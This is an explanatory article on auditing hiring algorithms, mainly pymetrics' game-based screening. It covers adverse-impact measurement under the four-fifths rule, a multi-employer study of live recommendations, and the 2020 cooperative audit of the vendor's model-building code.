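# Auditing Hiring Algorithms in Use: Fixed Tests, Live Outcomes and Access to Data

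## How hiring algorithms screen applicants and how adverse impact is measured

Hiring algorithms are programs that score, rank or filter job applicants. Many employers buy them from outside vendors and use them early in hiring, when there are more applications than recruiters can read. Since 1978, US agencies have had a numerical benchmark for whether a selection procedure disadvantages a racial group or one sex, and vendors, auditors and researchers now apply it to algorithms. Some run the algorithm on a fixed set of test data, usually before it scores any real applicants. Others examine its results for people who applied. The two approaches can produce different findings about the same vendor.

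### From application to decision

Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, divide hiring into four stages: sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. Sourcing builds a pool of candidates, screening picks the ones to interview, and selection ends in offers. The algorithms discussed here are used for screening.

The example throughout is pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants with online games. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained its records for December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

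Suppose someone applies for an analyst job at a bank that uses pymetrics. The bank sends her to the vendor's platform, where she plays 12 or 16 games. In one, she pops balloons, which is meant to measure her tolerance for risk (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Others are meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. The software turns her play into a long list of numbers, called features. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses the features if she applies to another of its clients within 330 days.

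A model then scores the features. For each client, pymetrics trains a binary classifier, which learns to tell two classes of examples apart. The positive examples are the gameplay features of at least 50 people who already hold the role at that employer, and the negative examples are random profiles from the vendor's database. A high score means that the applicant plays more like the bank's current analysts than like the people in the database at large. It predicts good work only to the extent that playing like those analysts correlates with doing the job well. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a study of automated hiring from a UK perspective, describes the positive examples as top performers, which would tie the score more closely to performance. Bommasani and colleagues describe them only as current employees, and say that employers influence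 the model mainly by choosing them. They had no independent measure of how well the models pick good workers.

The score lies between 0 and 1. In the published analyses, a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend" and a score below 0.5 as "do not recommend". Some clients prefer three levels, with "highly recommend" at the top, and others get five. An employer that considers only applicants in the top level is in effect using a cutoff higher than 0.5, and the groups may fare differently at that cutoff.

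After that the decision is the employer's. The average position drew 2,404 applications, and on average the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants. A position with exactly those numbers would have about 1,400 recommended applicants, presumably far more than it has interviews to give. So three outcomes need keeping apart:

- the recommendation, which the vendor's software produces;
- the interview, which the employer grants or withholds;
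- the hire, which the employer also decides, usually on much more information.

The pymetrics records contain only the recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection because, they argue, nobody can review 2,404 applications by hand. This assumption seems reasonable for hiring at that volume, but they also cite earlier work on smaller pools, in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18 to 31% of the time. A positive recommendation is not equivalent to being hired, since it only places the applicant among those a recruiter may look at.

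Any measurement of how groups fare depends on choices made by the vendor, the employer and the applicant. The vendor builds the games and models and stores the features and scores. The employer picks the employees used as training examples, decides whether the vendor may ask applicants for their race and gender, and chooses what to do with the recommendations. The applicant decides where to apply and, if asked, whether to state her race.

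### How common these tools are

Estimates of AI use in hiring vary widely with what the survey counts. The newest figures come from *State of AI in HR*, a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human-resources professionals by SHRM, their professional association. Of those surveyed, 39% reported that their HR function used AI, and 27% reported AI in recruiting. Among organizations with 5,000 or more employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR. The share that screens applicants with AI is probably below 27%, because SHRM lists writing job postings and scheduling interviews among the most common recruiting uses, alongside screening and matching resumes. But some respondents may not think of an older scoring product as AI.

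Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a plain-language summary of the pymetrics study by its own authors, puts the share of US employers with AI screening tools much higher, at 90%. The number comes from *Hidden Workers*, a report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues that Harvard Business School and Accenture published in September 2021. They surveyed over 2,250 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, and more than 90% of the employers in the survey used a recruiting management system to filter or rank candidates initially. This is a broader category than AI screening, since such a system may simply reject everyone who lacks a degree or has a gap in employment. The figure is good evidence that some kind of automated filtering is normal, but poor evidence about the use of machine-learning models like those of pymetrics.

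The available figures for individual vendors describe their reach among large clients rather than their market share. Bommasani and colleagues report that, as of May 2023, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten biggest US federal agencies relied on algorithms from HireVue, which has offered video interviews, questionnaires and games. These figures don't include how many applicants those clients screen with HireVue, or for which jobs.

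Raghavan and colleagues searched lists of recruiting start-ups in April 2019 and found 18 vendors of algorithmic pre-employment assessments, 14 of which had 50 or fewer employees. Eleven vendors offered questionnaires, six analyzed video interviews and six used games, with some overlap. Because pymetrics used only games, results about its models may not apply to software that screens resumes.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

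The standard for measuring adverse impact comes from US employment law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both openly unequal treatment and disparate impact, which occurs when a procedure that looks neutral selects one group at a substantially lower rate, whatever the employer intended. The employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is valid and necessary for the business, but a plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative with less impact and little extra cost.

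How large a gap has to be before it counts is a matter for the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Four federal bodies adopted them jointly, among them the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII against employers and that now, according to the National Law Review, plans to rescind them. The Guidelines define the selection rate as the proportion of applicants who are "hired, promoted, or otherwise selected". For a screening algorithm, researchers read "selected" as "recommended". If $n_g$ people from group $g$ apply and the algorithm recommends $k_g$ of them, the selection rate is

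$$s_g = \frac{k_g}{n_g}.$$

The impact ratio compares this with the rate of the most selected group, $g'$:

$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{g'}}.$$

Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio by itself is fragile, though. With five applicants in each group, a single decision can push it across the line. Bommasani and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the difference between the two rates be statistically significant. They check this with a two-sample z-test, which first pools the groups to get one overall selection rate,

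$$\hat{p} = \frac{k_g + k_{g'}}{n_g + n_{g'}},$$

and then divides the gap between the groups by the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if both groups had that same underlying rate:

$$z = \frac{s_{g'} - s_g}{\mathrm{SE}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n_g} + \frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n_{g'}}}.$$

A value of 1.96 or more counts as significant. If the underlying rates were equal, a gap that large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time.

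Suppose the algorithm recommends 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The selection rates are 0.6 and 0.4, and the impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67. The pooled rate is 100 / 200 = 0.5, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/100 + 0.25/100} \approx 0.071$, and $z$ is 0.2 / 0.071, or about 2.8. Both conditions hold, so the position shows adverse impact against the second group.

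If each group has only ten applicants, with six recommended in one and four in the other, the ratio is still 0.67, but $z$ drops to about 0.9 and the gap could easily be luck. With 10,000 applicants in each group and rates of 50% and 45%, $z$ is about 7, so the gap is almost certainly real, but the ratio is 0.9 and the rule does not flag it. From here on, a finding of adverse impact requires both conditions, because the ratio measures the relative size of the gap and $z$ indicates whether it could easily be luck.

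The text of the Uniform Guidelines is looser than this two-part test. A gap too small to breach the four-fifths rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. The rule is also set out without a particular statistical test, and Raghavan and colleagues note that legal scholars disagree about how, or whether, to turn it into one. The threshold has still shaped the industry. Three of the 18 vendors in their 2019 review, including HireVue and pymetrics, referred to the four-fifths rule on their websites.

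### What a ratio below 0.8 means

The result also depends on which of the three outcomes goes into the formula. In the example above, the algorithm recommended 60 of 100 applicants from the first group and 40 of 100 from the second. If the employer then hires six people from each group, the impact ratio for hiring is 1, despite the disparity in recommendations. If it hires nine from the first group and three from the second, the ratio is 0.33, well below the 0.67 for recommendations. But so few people are hired that the z-value is only about 1.8, and the difference is not statistically significant. Because there are many more recommendations than hires, statistical tests detect disparities much more easily at the recommendation stage, although disparities there matter less directly than disparities in hiring.

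Federal agencies have traditionally looked first at the total selection process for a job, an approach the Uniform Guidelines call the "bottom line". If the whole process shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually do not act against a single component, such as a screening test. This policy describes how the agencies use their own discretion, and it has exceptions. An algorithm's recommendations are only one component, so a regulator who follows the Guidelines and sees a disparity in them would normally want to know about the rest of the process. The Guidelines place their duties on the "user" of a procedure, which here means the employer that relies on the score.

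Adverse impact can prompt an inquiry, but it does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law. The Guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the user has validated it, with evidence that it relates to job performance, or can otherwise justify it. Bommasani and colleagues say they cannot settle the legal question for pymetrics because they could not see how the vendor developed its models. They therefore do not know whether a less discriminatory model was available that would have served the employers equally well.

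### Static audits and live outcomes

All these quantities can be computed for any set of people with scores and group labels, whether or not they are applicants. A static audit runs the algorithm on a fixed set of data and works out the rates, usually before the algorithm scores anyone for a job. Vendors do something similar in-house. For example, pymetrics says it checks candidate models against the four-fifths rule before release. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues set out to examine this process in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*. The published version, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, is the best-known static audit of a hiring vendor. Outside researchers at Northeastern University carried out the audit in 2020 with funding from pymetrics, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company.

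A live outcome is what the algorithm, or the employer using it, decided about a real applicant for a real job. Adverse impact is calculated with the same formulas as in a static audit, but for different people. In a static audit, the auditor or the vendor determines who is in the data. In live use, the data covers whoever applied for the position, and nobody knows the make-up of that group beforehand. An impact ratio depends on the model, the threshold and the group of people, so a model with a threshold of 0.5 can pass on the test data and fail on the applicants for a particular job, or the reverse.

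Live outcomes also have the same three layers described earlier. The 2026 study of pymetrics covered real recommendations for real positions, which no static audit can do, but it did not cover whom the 156 employers interviewed or hired.

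## What each kind of study can observe

A full audit of live outcomes would follow real applicants from the algorithm's score to the employer's final decision, and would follow the same people to other employers. That takes five pieces of information:

- the algorithm's output for each application, because otherwise nobody can separate a disparity in the algorithm from one that recruiters add later;
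- the real applicants for each position, because impact ratios depend on who applies;
- those applicants' protected characteristics, such as race, sex and age;
- the employer's final decision, since a recommendation is neither an interview nor a job;
- an identifier that follows a person from one employer to the next, since otherwise ten rejections of one person look the same as single rejections of ten people.

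An applicant's scores, hiring outcomes and race are rarely all recorded in one place. Suppose the applicant from the earlier example plays the pymetrics games for a bank and then applies to an insurer that also uses pymetrics. Each company knows whether it hired her, but not that she applied to the other. The vendor has both of her scores under one ID, but may not know whether either company hired her. She knows how both applications ended, but probably not how the software scored her. Her race may be in the bank's files, in the vendor's files or in neither.

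So researchers work with whichever pieces they can get, and none of the usual designs covers all five:

| Research design | Algorithm's output | Real applicants | Protected characteristics | Final decision | Same person across employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study of one employer or platform | Sometimes | Yes | Some | Often | No |
| Correspondence study | No | No, fictitious | Yes, set by the researchers | No, first reply only | Only by grouping similar résumés |
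| Static audit | Yes | Not in a live application | If the test data include them | No | No |
| Survey of vendors' statements | No | No | No | No | No |
| Records of a public employment agency | No, only the shortlist | Yes, except those the search left out | Gender, age and origin, with gaps | Not systematically | Counts candidate–vacancy pairs |
| Records of one vendor (pymetrics) | Yes | Yes | Race for about 40% | No | Yes, among that vendor's clients |

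### One employer or platform

An employer's own records usually cover more of the hiring process than other sources do. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used records from a Fortune 500 firm hiring for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The records showed who applied, whom the recruiters interviewed and whom the firm hired. For a small subset of the hires, they also included performance ratings and promotions.

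The researchers then built two screening algorithms and simulated whom each would have picked for interview. A conventional model used past cases to predict each applicant's chance of receiving and accepting an offer, and picked those with the highest chances. An exploring model also raised the scores of applicants whose chances were harder to predict, so that the firm would learn more about people it had seldom interviewed.

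Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of the applicants recruiters interviewed. Their share would have fallen to 4.2% under the conventional model and risen to 24.3% under the exploring model. So the choice of algorithm can greatly change the racial mix of interviewees, even with the same applicants and employer. Both models also seemed to pick better candidates than the recruiters did. An estimated 32% of the conventional model's picks and 27% of the exploring model's picks would have been hired, compared with 10% of the recruiters' picks.

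But neither algorithm screened anyone live. The firm also had hiring outcomes only for people it had interviewed, so Li and colleagues had to estimate the outcomes for everyone else, for example from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. More data of the same kind would not remove this problem, because an employer does not learn how the applicants it turns away would have done.

Field experiments can measure what a tool does in live use. *Voice AI in Firms*, by Jabarian and Henkel, reports an experiment in which about 70,000 applicants for real jobs were randomly assigned to an interview with either a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters then evaluated all the interviews and made the hiring decisions. Applicants who spoke to the AI agent were 12% more likely to get an offer. This result shows a causal effect on real final decisions, but for a tool that collects information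 for recruiters rather than one that decides whom they should consider.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, ran two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1. Its software interviews applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and writes a report that rates their skills. In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four kinds of engineering job completed the interview. The researchers split them at random between recruiters who saw the report and recruiters who saw only the résumé and a résumé score. A hiring manager who did not know about the split interviewed everyone on the two shortlists. Of the candidates whose recruiters had seen the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of the others, a difference of 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of 8.5.

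The other experiment put the AI interview into a normal hiring process for a single junior engineering job, with 34,493 applicants. The platform invited 25,536 of them to the interview, and only a quarter completed it. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from the invited group and 35 from the rest, so the main result depends on just 70 finalists. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher for the invited finalists, but when the researchers randomly reshuffled the group labels, a gap that large appeared about 15% of the time. Adjusting for candidates' characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points and makes it statistically significant.

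Neither experiment provides much evidence about adverse impact by race. Aka and colleagues inferred gender from names, and race is not among the variables they list. Two of the four authors are affiliated with micro1. The team also checked the LinkedIn profiles of 3,641 applicants five months later, which gave a limited view of the wider labor market. Among those invited to the AI interview, 22.4% of the people who completed it reported a new job, against 16.0% of those who did not. LinkedIn profiles show the jobs people got but not their rejected applications.

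### Many employers, fictitious applicants

A correspondence study can cover many employers because the researchers invent the applicants. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per job. They sent the applications in pairs, randomly giving one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They then recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

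Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for other characteristics, the researchers found a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the contact rate for Black names. They can attribute the gap to the names because they assigned the names at random. The gap varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Using a method that limits the expected share of false accusations to 5%, Kline and colleagues concluded that 23 of the companies discriminated against Black applicants.

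Dividing one of these contact rates by the other gives 0.92, which is above 0.8, but this is not an impact ratio for real applicants because the researchers made the Black and white applicants equivalent on paper. Real groups of applicants can differ in experience, test results and where they apply. If a screening test gives one group lower scores on average, it can cause adverse impact that an experiment with matched résumés would miss.

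This experiment could not have caught such a test, because the researchers filled in passing answers wherever an employer required a personality test or another assessment. They observed only the employer's reply and could not tell whether it came from a recruiter, a program or some combination.

Kline and colleagues did make an indirect check by comparing racial gaps across the outside providers that hosted the hiring websites of 83 of the 108 companies. The standard deviation of the gaps was 0.59 points across providers and 1.85 points across companies, which implies that providers account for about 10% of the variance between companies, or $(0.59/1.85)^2$. (The article's text gives a much smaller share, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) They conclude that the platforms are not an important driver of the differences between firms. That still seems reasonable at 10%, but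 a website's host is a poor indicator of whether an algorithm scored the applicant. Bommasani and colleagues later reused the data as a comparison for repeated rejection.

Researchers can also apply as themselves. For Upturn's *Essential Work*, they submitted one application to each of 15 large employers of hourly workers in 2020 and early 2021, using an author's legal name, and recorded each step and the web traffic. This is a good way to learn which tests applicants have to take, but one application per employer leaves no groups to compare.

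### Fixed tests and vendors' statements

In a static audit, researchers can examine the algorithm itself, which they cannot do in a correspondence study, but they have no live outcomes. The 2020 audit of pymetrics was a static audit, as is most current testing of language models as résumé screeners. For example, *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compares a single judgment by a model with an exchange between two AI agents, one acting for the candidate and one for the employer. The two procedures passed similar numbers of applications, but not the same ones, and some selections did not recur when the researchers repeated the procedure. A fixed test is well suited to finding such instability because researchers can rerun it as often as they like. But the résumés were artificial and nobody was hiring, so the researchers could not determine which procedure was more accurate or fairer.

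Vendors' public statements are even weaker evidence. When Raghavan and colleagues reviewed 18 vendors in 2019, public claims were most of what an outsider could get. Their review remains useful as a history of what the industry said about bias. A vendor that mentions the four-fifths rule on its website evidently knows the rule, but the mention does not show how its models treat applicants. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment AI, Zhao and Wei (2026) similarly accept company documents as evidence of a product's design and scale, but not as independent evidence that it works.

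### Records that span many employers

An intermediary between applicants and employers can have records on both. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send shortlists to employers. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. Overall outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but women's impact ratio at the shortlisting stage was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs. The records included no one aged 55 or over, although that group made up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Comparing selection rates could not have revealed this absence, because a selection rate can't be calculated for a group with no applicants.

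The audit could not trace these gaps to the software. Neither the agency nor the auditor had access to TalentClue's ranking logic, and the agency kept no record of the candidates a search left out. It also did not systematically record what employers did with the shortlists. About 24% of the records had no gender data.

The pymetrics records are stronger on the algorithm's output, the weakest point of Barcelona's records. They contain 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 applicants. Bommasani and colleagues received the data under a contract with the vendor. Each row records one application's date, position, employer, scoring model, score and recommendation. The researchers also had the applicants' gameplay features. An anonymous ID links applications from the same person. Before the analysis, the researchers removed models that had never scored real applicants, applications without a score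 and near-identical duplicates.

About 84% of the applicants submitted only one application, and 534,180 people submitted more than one, sometimes perhaps to the same employer. Only 522 people submitted exactly ten, so findings about people with many applications are based on small groups. The records also don't include applications to employers that did not use pymetrics, so someone with one application and one negative recommendation in the data may have had several interviews elsewhere.

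### What the pymetrics records lack

Race is missing for 59.83% of applicants. Some declined to state it, but employers also decide whether pymetrics may ask, so the gaps probably cluster at particular employers. The researchers did not have applicants' names, which others sometimes use to guess race, and they did not try to fill the gaps. They tested a position only if at least 30 of its applicants had reported their race. This left 772 of the 1,746 positions for the analysis of Black applicants and 883 for Asian applicants.

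Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that they have underestimated the total adverse impact. That seems right for the number of people affected, since the untested positions presumably include some with adverse impact. It is less clear that they have underestimated the share of positions affected. Employers that let a vendor ask about race may differ from those that don't, so the share could be higher or lower among the untested positions.

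Location data are also incomplete, which makes it unclear how far the US legal standard applies. The country is known for only about 46% of applicants, and roughly a third of those reported living in the United States. Applicants may live in a different country from the job, so these figures don't show how many of the positions US law covers, though it probably covers far fewer than all of them.

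The records stop at the recommendation, so they don't show whether recruiters narrowed or widened the disparities, or whether other screening tools played a part. They also lack any independent measure of the applicants' quality or the models' validity. An investigator can compute an impact ratio without this information, but it matters for interpreting repeated rejection. If ten models reject the same person, they may all have made the same mistake, or the person may have been a poor fit for all ten jobs.

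Adding the employers' hiring records would only partly help, because rejected applicants have no job performance to measure. In an interview with Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, suggested that employers should ideally let a random subset of applicants through the first stage, whatever the algorithm recommends, and see how they fare. This would give an employer direct evidence about the people its algorithm normally screens out, but it would require some extra interviews.

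Finally, the records come from one vendor, and the researchers say they know of no viable way to get equivalent data from others. So nobody can yet check whether the results hold beyond game-based tests.

### Whether the study is the first of its kind

Bommasani and colleagues make this claim in a broad and a narrow form. The broad form, that theirs is the first study of deployed algorithmic hiring decisions across several employers with a single vendor, is doubtful. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Danielle Li had already studied 15 firms that used the same company's online job test. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers who appeared to overrule it more often made worse hires on average. Bommasani and colleagues themselves cite this work as evidence about hiring algorithms, though one could object that a job test is not a hiring algorithm. Researchers at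 pymetrics, the vendor in the Bommasani study, had also published selection rates pooled across its clients.

None of the earlier studies described here contradicts the narrow claim that no earlier dataset contained real algorithmic outcomes for the same applicant at several employers. Hoffman and Kahn had data on actual hires, which the pymetrics records lack, but they studied how managers used the test rather than what happened to one applicant at several firms. Bana told Smith that, to her team's knowledge, no other independent researchers have had this kind of access, and that the earlier papers she had seen covered a single firm or one to three positions. She also said that her paper contains no causal evidence because it lacks the experimental or quasi-experimental variation that some of those smaller studies had.

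## What an audit on fixed test data can show

In the summer of 2020, six years before the study of live recommendations came out, four computer scientists at Northeastern University read the code that pymetrics used to build its models and tried to make it produce a biased model. Wilson and colleagues call this a cooperative audit, in which the company knows about the audit and gives the auditors code, documents and data that outsiders would not normally see. In an internal audit, a company's own staff do the work. In the usual external audit, researchers have no privileged access and often no permission. Cooperative audits have also been done on government systems. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on data access for auditors, cites one of a Danish government model that assesses the risk of long-term unemployment.

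A company that expects an audit can prepare for it. The Northeastern team tried to limit this by keeping its tests secret and not explaining its requests for more data. But pymetrics knew which part of its product the auditors would examine and that they might use synthetic data. The auditors also assumed that the code and data they received were those the company actually used. They got some confirmation from a live demonstration, in which a company data scientist trained, tested and deployed a model. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, a policy paper that otherwise rates this audit well, argues that auditors should generally not assume good faith and should look for signs of manipulation.

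### How pymetrics built and tested a model

For each model, the company put together three datasets:

- The "in group" held the gameplay of high performers already in the role at the client, typically 50 to 100 people.
- The "out group" was a sample from the company's database, meant to approximate the people who might apply.
- The "bias group" usually held more than 10,000 past players who had answered an optional survey about their gender and race, with equal shares from each protected group.

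The software trained the model only on the in group and the out group, neither of which had demographic labels. In the code that the auditors saw, each player had 64 features, and the software searched for a good subset of them. It trained a model on one subset, checked how well the model distinguished the two groups, ran it on the bias group to compare results for men, women and each racial group, and then tried other subsets. The results on the bias group helped determine which model the software chose.

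The company usually sorted players at two cutoffs. Players below the 50th percentile of scores were "not recommended", those between the 50th and 70th were "recommended", and those above the 70th were "highly recommended". (The 0.5 cutoff in the later study is presumably the 50th percentile.) The company calculated the lowest impact ratio among the two genders and among five racial and ethnic categories. Its rule was to release a model only if these ratios were at least 0.8 at both cutoffs. If no model qualified, the company could ask the client to reconsider which employees to use as examples, or give up on the model.

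Testing both cutoffs matters because the same gap in scores produces a lower ratio of pass rates at a stricter cutoff. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. At the 50th percentile, about 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other group clear the cutoff, for a ratio of 0.85. At the 70th, the rates are about 33.5% and 26.5%, and the ratio drops to 0.79, so the model would pass the audit at the first cutoff and fail it at the second.

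With roughly 2,000 players in each racial group, pass rates of 55% and 44% would give a z-value of about 7, so statistical significance hardly matters at this stage and the result depends in practice on the ratio. A more serious worry is that the search and the final check use the same players. The search favors models that happen to do well on those players, which probably makes the final ratio slightly better than it would be for new ones. The effect should be small with 10,000 players, but Wilson and colleagues describe no second labeled dataset that could be used to measure it.

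### The code and the attempts to fool it

The auditors worked mainly with Jupyter notebooks, which are documents that combine code, results and notes. They received eight:

- one blank template, from which the company's data scientists start;
- five notebooks that the company picked at random from its client work of the previous six months;
- one for a client that had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact test;
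- one with the datasets behind it, which let the auditors rerun the model.

Wilson and colleagues could recalculate the results for only one client's model, the one whose notebook came with the data. They spent most of their time on that notebook, and they do not say how the model was chosen.

They set out to answer five questions:

1. Does the code calculate the four-fifths test correctly, for all seven groups?
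2. Do the models use demographic data as an input?
3. Can someone get a biased model past the test by supplying bad training data?
4. Are there safeguards against mistakes or malice by the company's own staff?
5. Do any assumptions in the preparation of the data make the test misleading?

Reading the code was enough to confirm that it calculated the ratios correctly and that the training data contained no demographic labels or obvious stand-ins for them, such as zip codes. But gameplay carries some information about who is playing. Depending on the statistical test, 30 to 47% of the features had significantly different distributions for men and women, although with this many players even small differences are statistically significant. A model could therefore disadvantage women without receiving gender as an input, so testing outcomes is more useful than checking inputs.

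For the attacks, the auditors assumed that a client could manipulate the in group however it liked. It might supply only white men, or have one employee play the games 50 times and pass off the results as those of 50 people. Wilson and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistically strong, since the client would also have to deceive the company's job analyst, who helps to select the employees. They created in groups, including some with too many white men, and ran them through the code. Every path through the code led to the adverse impact test. The search either found a model that passed despite the skewed examples, or found none and the process stopped.

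This is good evidence that passing the test did not depend on the client having a diverse or honestly chosen set of employees. But all the attacks targeted the in group, and none changed the people the models were tested on.

The safeguards that relied on people were less strict than those built into the code. The notebook did not prevent a data scientist from uploading a model without testing it, and the production system did not repeat the test. Instead, the company required its data scientists to fill in a checklist of over 100 questions, copy out the pass rates by hand and justify any departure from the template. A second data scientist then reviewed the notebook and the checklist. The auditors judged from the design of this procedure that it offered "a reasonable level of assurance", but they give no figures on the mistakes it caught or missed.

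### Filling in missing values

The most detailed test concerned the data missing when players skip a game or lose their connection. The company replaced each missing feature with that feature's median. This could distort the adverse impact test if some groups have more missing features than others, or if a group's typical value is far from the overall median. Wilson and colleagues found signs of both problems. Black players in particular tended to have more missing features, and many features had different distributions across racial groups.

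To compare the median with six other ways of filling in missing values, the auditors kept only the players with complete data, which cut the bias group from 10,786 people to 8,120. They deleted between 10% and 50% of each feature's values at random, filled them in with each method and compared the results with the real data. The median did worst, and a decision tree, which predicts a missing value from the player's other features, did best. One weakness is that real gaps are not scattered at random. In the two games for which the auditors show the pattern, most players who were missing any of the game's features were missing most or all of them.

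A poor method of filling gaps matters for adverse impact only if it changes the ratios, so the auditors also ran the company's chosen model on the full bias group, filling the real gaps with each method in turn. The model met the four-fifths rule with every method at cutoffs up to 80, and the ratios barely changed at cutoffs below 90, so the crude method was good enough for this model.

They also trained new models on data filled in by each method. According to the published paper, which has pymetrics employees among its authors, no alternative outperformed the original in fairness or predictive performance. The results in the auditors' own report are more mixed. The decision-tree version had a clearly higher impact ratio at a cutoff of 80, but it identified only 68% of the successful employees, compared with 75% for the original. Another version had similar ratios to the original and identified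 77%. The auditors caution that these results may not carry over to other datasets. Still, such comparisons matter legally because they can reveal the less discriminatory alternative that a plaintiff needs.

### What the audit left out

Wilson and colleagues wrote that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to a list of exclusions and limitations. They had accepted some of the exclusions beforehand, agreeing not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, the demographic categories or the decision to test models after training.

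They also agreed not to examine intersectional groups, such as Black women. Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women play the games, and the model recommends 40 of the Black women and 55 from each of the other groups. It therefore recommends 47.5% of women and 55% of men, and the same percentages of Black and white players, respectively. Both ratios are 0.86, so the model passes. But the ratio of the rate for Black women to that for each other group is 0.73. According to the paper, the company was interested in examining these groups, but there was a concern that choosing a less predictive model to meet a standard outside the regulations could create grounds for a legal dispute.

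The audit also did not assess the validity of the games, meaning whether they pick people who would be good at the job. Wilson explained in HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022) that he was not a cognitive scientist and did not feel qualified to judge this. The omission is large, because a fairness test cannot detect a useless tool. A program that recommended applicants by coin toss would have impact ratios close to 1 in any large group. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper on AI résumé screening, argues that fairness evaluations often assume the tool is competent. The company did show the auditors validation results in a confidential presentation, and the auditors urged it to publish them.

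The verdict also covers only the standard product as it was in the summer of 2020. The company could change the features, the groups it tested or the fairness criterion for individual clients, and the auditors make no claims about those versions. The auditors also had no data from four new reasoning games, presumably the ones that bring the total to 16 in the later records. They did not audit the company's back-testing, which is its own yearly check of impact ratios on real applicants.

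### Whether the bias group resembles real applicants

The last omission matters because the auditors themselves questioned whether the players in the bias group resemble the people who apply for a real job. A ratio calculated on the bias group is informative about a job only if they do. For example, the Black players would need to play like the Black applicants for that job. The equal group sizes don't distort the ratio, because each pass rate is calculated within one demographic group, and they make every group large enough to measure.

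Wilson and colleagues say they could not audit this directly. They were concerned that everyone in the bias group had chosen to answer the demographic survey, since people who answer may differ from people who don't. They were also concerned that everyone in the group had applied to one of the company's earlier clients, so the group's make-up depended on which employers, jobs and places the company had served.

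Pymetrics told the auditors that over 75% of players completed its survey, but in the later records race is missing for most applicants. The company had also compared its survey with the records of four clients, which covered about 40,000 people. About 5,600 of them appeared in both sources. People disclosed their demographics to pymetrics more often than to the employers, and this was true across groups.

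The company reported players from 191 countries, about 40% of them in the United States, and models for 16 of the 23 major occupational groups in a US government classification, as evidence that its database was diverse. The auditors found this somewhat reassuring, but a varied database does not guarantee that a sample from it resembles the applicants for one job. The company matched the bias group to a job by language and device platform, and occasionally by region. A bank analyst job and a warehouse job in the same city could still attract very different applicants.

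The auditors' main answer to this problem is back-testing. The company said it would withdraw any model that failed the rule on real applicants and train a replacement. A white paper by pymetrics (2023) says the company checks models after release because the applicant pool can strongly affect the results. The safeguard is sensible, but the auditors did not examine it and had only the company's word that it worked.

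### What passing means

The audit provides good evidence that, in the summer of 2020, the company's standard process correctly applied the four-fifths test it advertised, and that a model that failed this test on the bias group was unlikely to reach a client. It provides no direct evidence that live positions met the four-fifths rule, because the auditors did not test any model on the applicants for a particular job. Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact at some live positions, which is compatible with the audit's findings because the two sets of results concern different groups of people.

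Descriptions of the audit can blur this distinction. The auditors write in their summary that the process produces models that conform to the four-fifths rule, without adding that they conform on the bias group. In Axios' *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring*, the company's chief executive, Frida Polli, describes the audit as a way to ensure that the company's tests did not produce a disparate impact on race or gender, which is broader than what the auditors checked. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the case as an example of accountable AI done well, which seems fair as a judgment of the process.

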